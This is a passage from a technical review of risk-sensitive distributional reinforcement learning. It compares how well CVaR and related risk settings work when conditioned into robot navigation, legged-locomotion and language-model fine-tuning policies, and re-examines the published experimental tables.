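With accurate sensors, the most comfortable setting matched the standard network's level of interference and took little more than half the time to cross. With noisy sensors, no value of α reduced interference to the standard network's level. Varying α across its whole range changed the crossing time by only about two seconds. Kamran and colleagues tried ten values of α and reported the best one for each measure, so these results are best cases.

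The safety layer kept every controller from colliding, so the experiment shows that α can trade speed against comfort, but not that it can control the risk of a crash. Kamran and colleagues also drew a new α at the start of each training episode instead of varying it only at deployment, so the network had already learned from both cautious and bold driving.

### Estimates for the wrong future

A *critic* is a network that estimates returns. A critic trained risk-neutrally estimates the returns that would follow if every later action maximised the mean return, and its estimates don't change when an operator asks for more caution.

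Suppose the robot can either take a detour with a guaranteed return of 10 or go to the narrow passage from the first section, where it can drive straight through or creep. Driving straight through has the higher mean return, so the critic's learned distribution for going to the passage is the one for driving straight through. At α = 0.2 that distribution scores −15, and the robot takes the detour. But a robot acting at α = 0.2 would have crept through the passage and received at least 30, so the low score came from a risk it would never have taken.

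The error can also make cautious actions look better than they are. Turning away from an obstacle for a moment seems to reduce the return only slightly if the critic's estimate assumes that the robot will then head straight for its goal. At the next step, the cautious robot makes the same comparison and turns away again. Each estimate includes only one short delay and omits the effect of turning away repeatedly.

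*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* contains a direct test at α = 0.05 in a maze with two routes. The short route crosses a zone where a guard sometimes imposes a large penalty, and the longer route avoids that zone.

| Method | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral critic | 3 | −73 |
| Same type of critic, CVaR used only when acting | −32 | −39 |
| CVaR used in training and when acting | −32 | −32 |
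| A method that found the long route | 2 | −7 |

Re-weighting only when acting reduced the worst losses, but it made the robot's behaviour erratic and the mean return fell sharply. Using CVaR in training as well made the critic consistent with the robot's behaviour, but improved the score only from −39 to −32, still 25 points short of −7. The robot learned to stay out of the guarded zone and never reach the target, a policy that always returns −32. A robot that learns only from its worst episodes gets almost no information about the long route, because successful episodes there are not among the worst.

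Dabney and colleagues used the same re-weighting during training for Atari, which requires a separate run for each risk level and so loses the method's computational savings. Their risk-averse policies did much better than risk-neutral ones in Asterix and Assault, but α = 0.1 lost some performance in two of the other four games. Lim and Malik later trained the same kind of policy on Asterix at α = 0.25 and found it worse than a risk-neutral one on both the mean and the CVaR. They stopped after 30 million steps and acknowledged that longer training might change the result.

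### The same boat, two very different results

Lin and colleagues trained their boat risk-neutrally and changed α only afterwards, so their results isolate the effect of re-weighting without retraining. The boat had to cross a 50-metre square of water containing obstacles and whirlpools that its sensors could not detect. Lowering α from 1 to 0.25 reduced the success rate from 94% to 87% in the easy setting, with four whirlpools and six obstacles, and from 76% to 60% in the hard setting, with eight whirlpools and ten obstacles. At α = 0.25, most failures occurred because the boat left the permitted area, which happened in 11% of easy runs and 29% of hard ones. Lin and colleagues thought the boat left because it was moving far away to avoid any risk. Repeatedly turning aside, as described above, would have the same effect.

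In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in the same simulator and got much worse results at low α. They also introduced PAIQN, a variant that changes both the training and how the boat chooses actions. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Setting when acting | Easy: IQN, Lin and colleagues | Easy: IQN, Zhang and colleagues | Easy: PAIQN | Hard: IQN, Lin and colleagues | Hard: IQN, Zhang and colleagues | Hard: PAIQN |
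|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 94 | 92.7 | 96.0 | 76 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| α = 0.75 | 94 | 92.0 | 96.7 | 78 | 67.3 | 81.3 |
| α = 0.5 | 94 | 54.7 | 94.7 | 76 | 43.3 | 82.7 |
| α = 0.25 | 87 | 30.7 | 8.7 | 60 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| α from obstacle distance | 95 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 81 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| α from tail variance | – | 89.3 | 96.0 | – | 65.3 | 72.0 |
| PAIQN's own rule | – | – | 97.3 | – | – | 86.7 |

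For the ordinary IQN, the two groups' results are within three points of each other at α = 1. At α = 0.5 they differ by 39 points in the easy setting and 33 in the hard one, and at α = 0.25 by 56 and 43. A likely reason is that risk-neutral training chooses actions only by their mean return. Two networks can therefore favor the same action but predict different tails, and nothing in training exposes the difference. Lin and colleagues evaluated one network picked at random from thirty. Zhang and colleagues' reported spread comes from three sets of layouts, not from repeated training, so their 30.7% may describe an unlucky network, and an operator can't tell in advance whether they have one.

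### Training with varied weights

PAIQN replaces α with a set of weights that add up to 1, one for each of K evenly spaced quantiles. It scores an action by the weighted average of its quantiles. Equal weights give the mean, and CVaR gives equal weight to the lowest quantiles and none to the rest.

During training, Zhang and colleagues draw new random weights x at every decision and mix them with equal weights:

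w_k = (1 − Δ)/K + Δx_k.

Most of the random weight usually falls on a few quantiles, so the boat experiences a wide range of preferences, some cautious and some reckless. The method uses the same kind of weights to choose a′ in the learning target. The mixing factor Δ shrinks during training. While Δ is above 1, the method sets any negative weights to zero and rescales the rest. The effect on the learned values provably vanishes as Δ goes to zero, apart from a small error from using finitely many quantiles, so training ends with an approximately risk-neutral critic.

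The variation disappears very early in training. Δ is about 5,000 divided by the number of steps so far, so it falls to 1 after roughly 5,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues followed the training configuration of Lin and colleagues, who trained for three million steps. If Zhang and colleagues trained for the same length, about 98% of the boat's actions were still random exploration at step 5,000. By the time the boat was choosing half of its own actions, at around 158,000 steps, the random weights made up only about 3% of the mixture. They may still have helped through the learning target, but such a brief effect seems unlikely to have added nine points to the success rate in the hard setting at α = 1. PAIQN also chooses its training actions with a fixed grid of quantiles instead of random draws, which makes the choices less noisy and could explain part of the gain.

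PAIQN still performed poorly at low settings of α. Its success rate in the easy setting was 94.7% at α = 0.5 but 8.7% at α = 0.25. The few boats that succeeded at 0.25 took 146 seconds on average, compared with 34 at α = 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to CVaR discarding the upper three quarters of the distribution. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bodnar and colleagues also trained simulated arms at α = 0.25, which discards just as much, and the arms succeeded 93% of the time. Grasping is a different task, but the arms' critics also matched their risk setting, whereas PAIQN's critic is risk-neutral by design.

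### A worst case over the weights

The trained PAIQN boat chooses actions without using α. For each action, the program finds the quantile weights that give the lowest score while keeping their KL divergence from equal weights within a limit ρ. The boat then takes the action whose lowest score is highest. The weights that give the lowest score are proportional to exp(−λz_k), where z_k is the k-th quantile, so worse outcomes receive more weight. The program adjusts λ until the divergence equals ρ. This adds about 12 milliseconds per decision.

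The rule is the entropic value at risk from the previous section, applied to the critic's estimates with ρ = log(1/α). Zhang and colleagues chose ρ = 0.005 for the boat, or an entropic α of 0.995. For the bold policy in the narrow passage, this re-weighting raises the probability of a crash from 10% to about 13% and lowers the score from 46.5 to 42.8, so the robot would still drive straight through. A small ρ subtracts about √(2ρ) standard deviations from the mean, or 0.1 here. If returns follow a bell curve, CVaR subtracts 0.42 standard deviations at α = 0.75 and 1.27 at α = 0.25. The most successful rule in the study was therefore close to risk-neutral.

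Its results were also close to those of the same network at α = 1. The success rate rose from 96.0% to 97.3% in the easy setting (two more successes in 150 runs), from 86.7% to 90.0% in the medium one (five more) and from 82.7% to 86.7% in the hard one (six more). In the hard setting, PAIQN with its own rule beat the risk-neutral IQN by 13.4 percentage points. The training accounts for 9.4 of these and the rule for 4. Zhang and colleagues tested no CVaR level between 0.75 and 1. A level of about 0.95 would have been roughly as cautious as their rule, so it is unclear whether the rule's form matters or only its mildness.

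The two adaptive rules in the table change α during the run. The distance rule uses the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the variance rule uses the variance in the lower tail of the predicted returns. With PAIQN in the hard setting, the distance rule scored 80.0% and the variance rule 72.0%, both below the 82.7% for a constant α = 1. With the ordinary IQN, the distance rule gained less than a point and the variance rule lost eight. Lin and colleagues had found that the distance rule gained five points in the hard setting.

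Zhang and colleagues ran a second test with a simulated indoor drone that had only four range sensors, each reaching about four metres. This time they trained the ordinary IQN with a different α in each episode.

| Network and rule | Success (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IQN, best fixed α (0.5) | 70.2 | 6.2 |
| IQN, tail variance | 68.7 | 6.0 |
| IQN, obstacle distance | 63.3 | 8.0 |
| PAIQN, best fixed α (1) | 84.0 | 7.5 |
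| PAIQN, tail variance | 84.0 | 7.3 |
| PAIQN, obstacle distance | 75.7 | 5.2 |
| PAIQN, own rule | 84.3 | 7.0 |

With its own rule, PAIQN's drone reached its goal more often than the IQN at α = 0.5 but also crashed slightly more often. The gain came from a drop, from about 24% to 9%, in runs that ended in neither success nor collision, presumably because time ran out. The distance rule gave PAIQN the fewest collisions but left more runs unfinished. For the drone, ρ was only 0.0001, which subtracts little more than a hundredth of a standard deviation, so PAIQN's own rule performed almost exactly like α = 1, as expected.

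Zhang and colleagues chose both values of ρ on separate validation scenarios and then kept them fixed. They did not test a physical robot. An operator could in principle adjust ρ instead of α, but the published results cover only one value per task, so they do not show whether larger values would make the boat more careful or send it out of bounds, as α = 0.25 did.

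## Training one control policy on many risk levels

A critic trained on the returns of one driving style gives misleading scores when an operator asks for another. To fix this, the critic and the policy (called the *actor* in this kind of training) both take the risk level α as an input. The critic's estimate at α = 0.2 then applies to a robot that keeps acting at α = 0.2. In the narrow-passage example, a well-trained critic of this kind would base its estimate on the robot creeping through, so the robot would no longer prefer the detour.

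### An early version for driving

In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained such a policy for simulated cars that had to turn left across oncoming traffic or merge onto a highway. The other drivers yielded, ignored the car or accelerated at random. Tang and colleagues had first tried to make the cars drive more safely by raising the collision penalty from 50 to values such as 1,000, but the cars then often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

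At the start of each episode, the training program drew a random α between 0.01 and 1 and kept it for the whole episode. The critic predicted only the mean and variance of the return, which amounts to assuming that the return is normally distributed. The CVaR of a normal distribution is its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and the multiple grows as α shrinks. The actor learned to choose the acceleration with the highest CVaR.

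The table shows the percentage of 100 trials that succeeded and, in brackets, the percentage that ended in a collision. In fast traffic, the other cars' top speed was 15 metres per second higher than in training, and for the left turn the traffic was also denser. DDPG is a standard risk-neutral algorithm, which Tang and colleagues trained with matching settings.

| Task | α = 0.02 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | α = 1 | DDPG |
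|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, training traffic | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 98 (2) | 85 (15) | 100 (0) |
| Left turn, fast traffic | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (3) | 79 (21) | 80 (20) |
| Merge, training traffic | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 92 (8) | 100 (0) |
| Merge, fast traffic | 1 (0) | 5 (0) | 57 (0) | 94 (1) | 91 (9) | 99 (1) |

For the left turn, lowering α had the effect an operator would want. But the most cautious cars almost never merged into fast traffic. A car that never merges gets a reward of 0 and a collision carries a penalty of 50, so waiting forever is the safest choice, as it was for the robot at the tight doorway. DDPG, which has no risk setting, merged more often than the conditioned policy did at any risk level.

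At α = 1, the conditioned policy had many more collisions than DDPG, even in the traffic it was trained on. The two should perform about equally well, since both maximise the mean return. The conditioned policy may do worse at this level because one network has to learn every level.

The published formula also wrongly multiplies the standard deviation by φ(α)/Φ(α), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the fraction of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The correct multiplier is φ(z)/α, where z is the point at which Φ(z) = α. Using α in place of z gives the CVaR at level Φ(α) instead of α. If the program followed the published formula, settings from 0 to 1 covered only true risk levels from 0.5 to 0.84. That would not explain the extra collisions at α = 1, because a true level of 0.84 is slightly cautious.

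Tang and colleagues' proof that the actor's update follows the gradient of CVaR is also weak evidence that the risk setting has an effect. It assumes that both the policy and the environment are deterministic, in which case the return has no spread and CVaR is just the mean. The experiments are better evidence. In CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, the same policy's collision rate on left turns rose from 0% at α = 0.2 to 24% at 0.5 and 42% at 1.

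### RC-DSAC step by step

Choi and colleagues replaced the bell curve with learned quantiles. Their method, *risk-conditioned distributional soft actor-critic* (RC-DSAC), extends DSAC, an earlier method with a fixed risk level. DSAC combines the quantile learning of implicit quantile networks with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions. SAC's actor outputs a probability distribution over speeds and turning rates. SAC adds a bonus to the reward to keep that distribution spread out, so the robot keeps trying alternatives.

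Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw α at random between 0 and 1 at the start of an episode and keep it until the end. Ten simulated robots run at once, each with its own α, and the program saves every step they take in a memory called the *replay buffer*.
2. Take a batch of saved steps (s, a, r, s′) from the buffer.
3. Choose an α for each saved step and let the current actor pick a next action a′ in s′ at that α.
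4. Draw 16 values each of τ and τ′, compute the error for every pair, and adjust the critic to reduce the quantile loss from the previous section. The error is δ = r + γ[Z_τ′(s′, a′; α) − κ log π(a′ | s′, α)] − Z_τ(s, a; α), where κ sets the size of the bonus for spread-out actions. The first Z comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the learning target stable.
5. Adjust the actor so that its actions score higher on the average of the critic's ψ(τ)-quantiles, plus the same bonus. For CVaR at α = 0.25, the actor learns from the lowest quarter of the predicted returns.

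The critic learns the whole return distribution at every α, and only the actor's score depends on the distortion function. The error in step 4 uses the same α on both sides, so the critic's estimates match the robot's future behaviour.

The program converts α into 64 numbers before passing it to either network. According to NAVER LABS, a single number is not a rich enough input for the policy to generalise well across levels. The 64 numbers have the form cos(πiα), one for each whole number i in a range, and those with larger i change faster as α changes. At i = 20, for example, the value is −1 for α = 0.25 and +1 for α = 0.3, so the network can easily distinguish these two nearby levels. A further layer turns the 64 numbers into 128 factors, which multiply the 128 numbers that summarise what the robot has sensed so far. This allows the risk level to strengthen or weaken any feature of the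 scene.

If α is drawn uniformly, about 5% of episodes have α below 0.05, at the cautious end of the range. The actor's score in these episodes depends entirely on the lowest quantiles, which are the hardest to learn. Liu and colleagues, who also draw levels at random to train language models, use a range that starts above 0.

RC-DSAC also reapplies the same α at every step, which, as shown earlier, optimises neither static nor nested CVaR. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) notes that this practice is widespread and can make estimates too optimistic or too conservative. Its method optimises the risk of the whole episode instead. Conditioning on α therefore corrects the critic's assumption about future behaviour but does not give α an exact meaning.

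### Stored and resampled levels

Choi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing α in step 3. The *stored* version uses the level the robot was acting at when it recorded the step. The *resampling* version draws a new level for every update.

Resampling is valid because a saved step records only that action a in state s led to reward r and state s′, which is true whatever α the robot had at the time. The risk level affects what the robot does next, which the update takes from the current actor and critic. Muni and colleagues used the same fact to update all 5,000 of their stock levels from each observed move.

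Resampling can help because it uses every episode to train the policy at every risk level. Suppose that early in training, the robot avoids the narrow passage whenever α is 0.2. With stored levels, episodes at 0.2 contain almost no experience of the passage, so the critic has little chance to learn that moving through slowly is safe. With resampling, steps recorded in the passage at less cautious levels also train the policy at α = 0.2. However, the critic may have to score actions that no robot has tried in that state, and its errors persist until some robot tries them.

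Resampling also helps if an operator changes α during a run. A robot that has driven boldly into a tight spot may then have to act cautiously in a state that cautious episodes rarely reach. Zhang and colleagues criticised training with one level per episode because it gives the policy little practice with changing levels. Resampling trains the cautious setting on states reached by bold driving, but it only partly addresses their objection because the critic still evaluates actions as if α will stay the same for the rest of the episode.

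### Collisions and rewards

Choi and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes in 500 randomly generated layouts and tested it for 500 episodes in 50 new layouts. They used two sensor settings. The narrow sensor covered about 86 degrees in front of the robot, and the sparse one gave 18 distance readings spaced 20 degrees apart all around the robot.

The table shows the mean number of collisions per episode. The fixed-level policies are DSAC agents. The first section describes the power rule at −1. At −2, the rule is more cautious and would raise the weight on the bold policy's crash from 10% to 27%.

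| Setting | Narrow: fixed-level | Narrow: stored | Narrow: resampled | Sparse: fixed-level | Sparse: stored | Sparse: resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | – | 1.00 | 0.59 | – | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| CVaR, α = 1 | – | 1.59 | 1.15 | – | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Power rule, −2 | 1.14 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
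| Power rule, −1 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Average of the four shared settings | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Average reward, same four settings | 425 | 450 | 470 | 493 | 498 | 488 |

Across the four settings that all three methods share, the resampled policies had 30% fewer collisions than the fixed-level policies with the narrow sensor and 62% fewer with the sparse sensor. This is surprising because each fixed-level policy had to learn only one risk level.

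The reward results are weaker. With the sparse sensor, the resampled policies earned slightly less than the fixed-level ones. With the narrow sensor they earned 45 points more, but most of that gap is due to one fixed-level policy, CVaR at α = 0.75, which averaged only 300. Without that policy, the gap is 9 points.

Lowering α generally reduced collisions for the resampled CVaR policy, though with the narrow sensor they rose slightly from α = 0.5 to 0.25. With both sensors, the separately trained CVaR policies had more collisions at α = 0.25 than at 0.75, even though the lower α was meant to make the policy more cautious.

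Caution explains only part of the improvement over ordinary SAC, which had 1.76 collisions per episode with the narrow sensor and 1.62 with the sparse one. With the sparse sensor, the resampled policy had 0.55 collisions per episode at α = 1, where it has no preference for caution. That is 1.07 fewer than SAC, and lowering α to 0.25 removed another 0.36. Choi and colleagues mention a conjecture that learning to predict quantiles helps a network represent its surroundings better. Training on varied risk levels could also explain the reduction at α = 1. A fixed-level DSAC policy trained at α = 1 would have separated these two explanations, but Choi and colleagues did not train one.

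They tested another kind of adjustable policy, which maximises the mean return but takes the size of the collision penalty as an input. Doubling the penalty reduced collisions only from 1.60 to 1.58 with the narrow sensor, but from 1.23 to 0.81 with the sparse sensor. The resampled policy had fewer collisions than this one at every α, although more than doubling the penalty might have narrowed the gap.

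### How much the comparison can bear

The number of collisions varied widely between episodes. For the resampled policy at α = 0.25 with the narrow sensor, the mean was 0.67 and the standard deviation was 2.06. Over 500 episodes, this gives a standard error of about 0.09. The corresponding fixed-level policy has a standard error of about 0.08, so the difference of 0.38 between the two means is roughly three times the standard error of that difference. This calculation treats the episodes as independent, but every ten episodes share a layout, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

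A bigger problem is that these figures don't measure how much the results would vary if Choi and colleagues trained the same agent again. They used fixed random seeds and appear to have trained each agent only once. For each sensor, the resampled averages come from two training runs, one for CVaR and one for the power rule, and the fixed-level averages come from four. The fixed-level policy that did poorly with the narrow sensor might just have come from an unlucky run. However, the conditioned policies achieved their results with half the total training, because every run was the same length.

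RC-DSAC did less well in the office runs. It had two minor collisions in eight runs, four settings in each direction, and both were at its less cautious settings (CVaR at α = 0.75 and the power rule at −1). The fixed-level policies had none in eight runs. However, the strongly cautious policy from the first section, trained at α = 0.25, took 22% longer than RC-DSAC at the same level. RC-DSAC's total time for the two directions was 221 seconds at both α = 0.25 and α = 0.75, so the CVaR setting had no effect on time on this course.

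NAVER LABS called the collision rates in simulation disappointing and partly blamed the low-cost sensors. Every agent it discussed averaged more than 0.15 collisions per episode. Lowering α can reduce the risk of an adjustable policy that collides this often, but not enough to make it safe.

### A walking robot with a risk setting

*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) trains a risk-conditioned policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The operator's command includes a risk setting along with the desired speed and direction, and training draws all of them at random. An amateur could use a cautious mode, and an expert could switch to a bolder one.

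In a comparison on this task with ten policies per method, DSAC failed to learn a proper walk and reached a return of about 21, while *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the usual method for legged robots, reached about 28. Schneider and colleagues therefore added a quantile critic to PPO, which matched PPO's return when they trained it without risk aversion. PPO learns only from fresh experience and then discards it, so each step trains only the risk level at which the robot took it, and there is no choice to make between stored and resampled levels. The update leaves the rewards that the robot has just collected unchanged and applies the distortion to the critic's predictions of later returns.

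Their main distortion function is the *Wang* rule, which shifts probabilities along a bell curve. If the total probability of an outcome and everything worse is p, the rule changes it to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + β). A positive β is cautious, zero is neutral and a negative β is risk-seeking. They trained the policy with β between −1.5 and 1.5. For the bold policy in the narrow passage, β = 1.5 raises the weight on a crash from 10% to 59%, and β = −1.5 lowers it to 0.3%. CVaR at α = 0.17 would also put 59% on the crash, but it would ignore all but the two lowest returns, whereas the Wang rule gives every return some weight. The CVaR version performed worst of the variants Schneider and colleagues tested, and they suspected that ignoring part of the distribution made training less stable.

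On a simulated obstacle course, the robot walked slowly under the cautious setting and descended steep stairs safely every time, but it did not attempt to climb a 55-centimetre barrier or step down into a pit. Under the risk-seeking setting, it usually got over the barrier but fell on the stairs in most attempts. The robot could not complete the whole route safely under either setting, so an operator would have to change the setting along the way.

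Schneider and colleagues then commanded the real robot to walk up two steps. The table gives the number of tries with each result. The published percentages correspond to eight tries per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one.

| Setting | 27 cm: refused | 27 cm: failed | 27 cm: climbed | 41 cm: refused | 41 cm: failed | 41 cm: climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
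| Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The robot could not climb the higher step at any setting, and only the cautious setting usually kept it from trying, which is what an operator would want. On the lower step, the robot did best at the risk-seeking setting and failed most often at the neutral one. With eight tries at each setting, the difference between one success and two is meaningless, but the table shows no evidence that caution helped the robot once it tried to climb.

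In simulation, the mean return generally rose as the setting became more cautious, although the neutral setting, which aims to maximise the mean, should have scored highest. Schneider and colleagues suggested that risk-seeking settings lead the policy to try high-reward actions that often fail. This explains the lower returns at risk-seeking settings, but not why a cautious setting would beat the neutral one. The policy may not have learned the neutral setting well, or the test conditions may have favoured caution. The result could also be chance, because they trained only one network per variant for this comparison.

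*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) conditions a policy on a risk parameter in the same way and also tests both the Wang rule and CVaR. It first trains a "teacher" policy in simulation that has access to an exact height map of the surroundings.

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) went back to training separate policies, for another four-legged robot, at five values of α and a risk-neutral one, with ten networks for each α. A training run took about 15 minutes on one workstation because 2,048 simulated robots learned in parallel. An operator could therefore train six separate policies in an hour and a half, so the time saved by a shared network hardly matters. The case for conditioning is stronger when training takes many hours or when the operator needs risk levels between the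 trained ones.

### Whole families of risk measures as an input

An RC-DSAC network handles only one type of distortion function, because its input is that function's parameter. Choi and colleagues had to train separate networks for CVaR and the power rule. *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo, Park and Woo, 2024) removed this restriction with GRIPS, a method that takes a description of the whole distortion function as its input.

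A distortion function is a curve that rises from left to right, so a list of points along it approximates it. GRIPS trains an *autoencoder*, which consists of an encoder network that compresses the points into a short code and a decoder network that reconstructs the curve from the code. One number in the code is the average height of the curve, which indicates how optimistic the risk measure is. The average is 0.5 for the ordinary mean and 0.25 for CVaR at α = 0.5. A third network pushes the codes to spread evenly over a fixed range, so that a random code in that range decodes to a plausible risk measure.

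The actor and critic then learn much as in RC-DSAC, with a random code in place of a random α. Like the resampling version, GRIPS draws one code for each episode and a new one for each update. It rejects codes whose average height exceeds a limit, because very optimistic measures can destabilise training. After training, the operator can supply any distortion function, and the encoder converts it into a code for the policy.

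A distortion function must never decrease, but an ordinary decoder can produce curves that fall in places. The GRIPS decoder uses only operations that preserve order, so its curves always rise. Yoo and colleagues tested the effect of this constraint in a small task where the best action was −1 for the worst case, 0 for CVaR at α = 0.5, and 1 for the mean. The constraint reduced the policy's errors for all three measures. Without it, the policy handled only the mean reasonably well.

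In larger tasks, GRIPS was compared with separate policies, each trained for the measure on which it was tested. GRIPS scored between 16% and 54% higher in a simulated self-driving task and between 4% and 54% higher in a stock-trading task. In a more volatile trading task, its scores ranged from 7% lower to 47% higher, excluding CVaR at α = 0.5, where the separately trained policy's score was an outlier.

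The results for simulated walking robots were mixed. GRIPS scored about 24% lower than the separately trained policies on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and about 53% higher on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. RC-DSAC showed the same loss and gain, so GRIPS's richer input does not seem to be the reason for the higher scores on Walker2d, though it does let an operator choose from many more risk measures. A more likely cause is that both methods train on varied risk levels.

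### Do varied risk levels improve exploration?

Yoo and colleagues think that training on varied risk levels helps because it makes the robot explore. A policy that acts boldly in one episode and cautiously in the next reaches more kinds of situations than a policy with a fixed risk level. They ranked three walking tasks by how much exploration matters, with HalfCheetah lowest, Hopper (a one-legged robot) in the middle and Walker2d highest. The loss on HalfCheetah and the gain on Walker2d fit this ranking. They argue that varied levels act only as noise where exploration matters little.

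Some independent support comes from Oh, Kim and Yun (2022), *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They changed the risk level on a schedule during training specifically to encourage exploration, and reported better performance for teams of agents in tasks where exploration is difficult. Zhang and colleagues' boat experiment is weaker evidence, because the random preferences had almost disappeared before the boat was choosing most of its own actions.

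Three walking tasks are too few to establish the explanation, and they also differ in whether a fall ends the episode. In the standard versions, it does for Hopper and Walker2d but not for HalfCheetah. Falls give the return distribution a long lower tail, which could affect a risk-averse learner whether or not it explores well.

Choi and colleagues' results allow a better test of whether exploration explains the benefit, although they did not present them as one. The stored and resampling versions both collect experience at varied risk levels, so if better exploration were the whole explanation, both should beat the fixed-level policies by similar amounts. With the narrow sensor, the stored version did no better than the fixed-level policies (0.95 collisions per episode against 0.91), while resampling reduced collisions to 0.64. With the sparse sensor, the stored version achieved a little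 over half of resampling's improvement. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using each experience to train many levels, and not just from collecting more varied experience, though this is only suggestive because there were so few training runs.

Another possible explanation is that fixed-level training works badly at low α. Like the robot in the guarded maze, a very cautious agent learns little from its successes, a weakness that *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) calls "blindness to success". Zeng and Dixit saw signs of this in their experiments at α = 0.25, where methods that directly maximised CVaR tended to learn less from successful episodes. Their own method avoids the problem by maximising the mean return while requiring the CVaR to stay above a moving threshold. A risk-conditioned network also trains at levels near 1, where successes count fully, and what it learns there about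 walking or steering can carry over to the cautious levels.

If this explanation is right, conditioning should help most at cautious settings. Choi and colleagues' results mostly fit this. At α = 0.25, resampling reduced collisions by 0.38 with the narrow sensor and by 0.57 with the sparse one. At α = 0.75, it increased collisions by 0.09 with the narrow sensor and reduced them by 0.21 with the sparse one. For the power rule, the more cautious setting gained more with the narrow sensor but less with the sparse one. Yoo and colleagues' results fit less well, because their summary of the gain on Walker2d covers a slightly risk-seeking measure as well as CVaR at α = 0.5, and a risk-seeking learner has no reason to neglect its successes.

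A direct test would collect experience at many risk levels but train the policy for only one. If that policy performed as well as the conditioned one, the benefit would come from exploration. If it did no better than an ordinary fixed-level policy, the benefit would have to come from learning several levels together. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Yoo and colleagues included this comparison in their main experiments.

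## Training one language model on many risk levels

A language model can take a risk level as an input, as a robot's policy can. An episode is one answer to a prompt. Each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word), and the model receives its reward when the answer is complete. Because the model draws tokens at random, it can answer the same prompt politely on one run and offensively on the next.

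The standard way to train a language model on rewards is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. A penalty keeps it close to a *reference model*, usually the version from before this stage. The return for answer y to prompt x is

G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

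where r is the reward model's score, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give the answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. Ordinary RLHF maximises the mean of G.

### Training for one fixed level

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained models for a single α. In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts. At first it learns from the whole batch, so that it also sees successful answers. Training then gradually narrows to the fraction α of answers with the lowest returns.

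One task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the small model GPT-2 reached an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. But it predicted normal text slightly less well, and its perplexity (higher is worse) rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

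The lowest returns in a batch come mostly from difficult prompts. Suppose a friendly prompt gets answers with returns of 8 and 9, and a hostile one gets 1 and 5. At α = 0.5, the method trains only on the two answers to the hostile prompt. It therefore protects against bad prompts more than against unlucky answers to ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues instead take the worst fraction separately for each prompt, which in this example means the answers with returns of 8 and 1.

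### The objective and the training loop

Their risk-conditioned version maximises

E_α E_x [CVaR_α(G(x, Y; α))],

where Y is an answer that the model writes when it receives both x and α. The outer averages run over random risk levels and prompts. The model receives α once and can see everything it has written so far, and training scores the whole answer. This avoids the problem with policies that reapply α at every step, so here α has its plain meaning: the worst fraction of answers to a prompt.

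Liu and colleagues use Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula instead of sorting the answers. The right threshold depends on the prompt and the risk level, so a small second network learns to predict it as η(x, α). Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw 8 prompts and give each a random α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
2. Let the model write 32 answers to each prompt at its level, and compute their returns.
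3. Move each threshold in proportion to 1 − (1/α) × the fraction of answers at or below it. At α = 0.25, the threshold falls if 12 of the 32 answers are below it, rises if only 4 are, and settles when 8 are.
4. Give each answer the score η − (1/α) max(η − G, 0), and make high-scoring answers more likely, with a correction for the reference penalty.

With α = 0.25 and a threshold of 5, answers with returns of 6 and 9 both score 5, while an answer with a return of 3 scores −3. The model therefore learns to avoid bad answers but gets no additional score for improving an answer whose return is already 5 or higher.

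### Three ways to feed in α

The simplest way is to put α in the prompt, with a sentence explaining that the model should minimise the average harm of, say, the worst 20% of its possible responses. The other two methods freeze the original network and add corrections to some of its weights:

W(α) = W_ref + m₁(α)ΔW₁ + … + m_K(α)ΔW_K.

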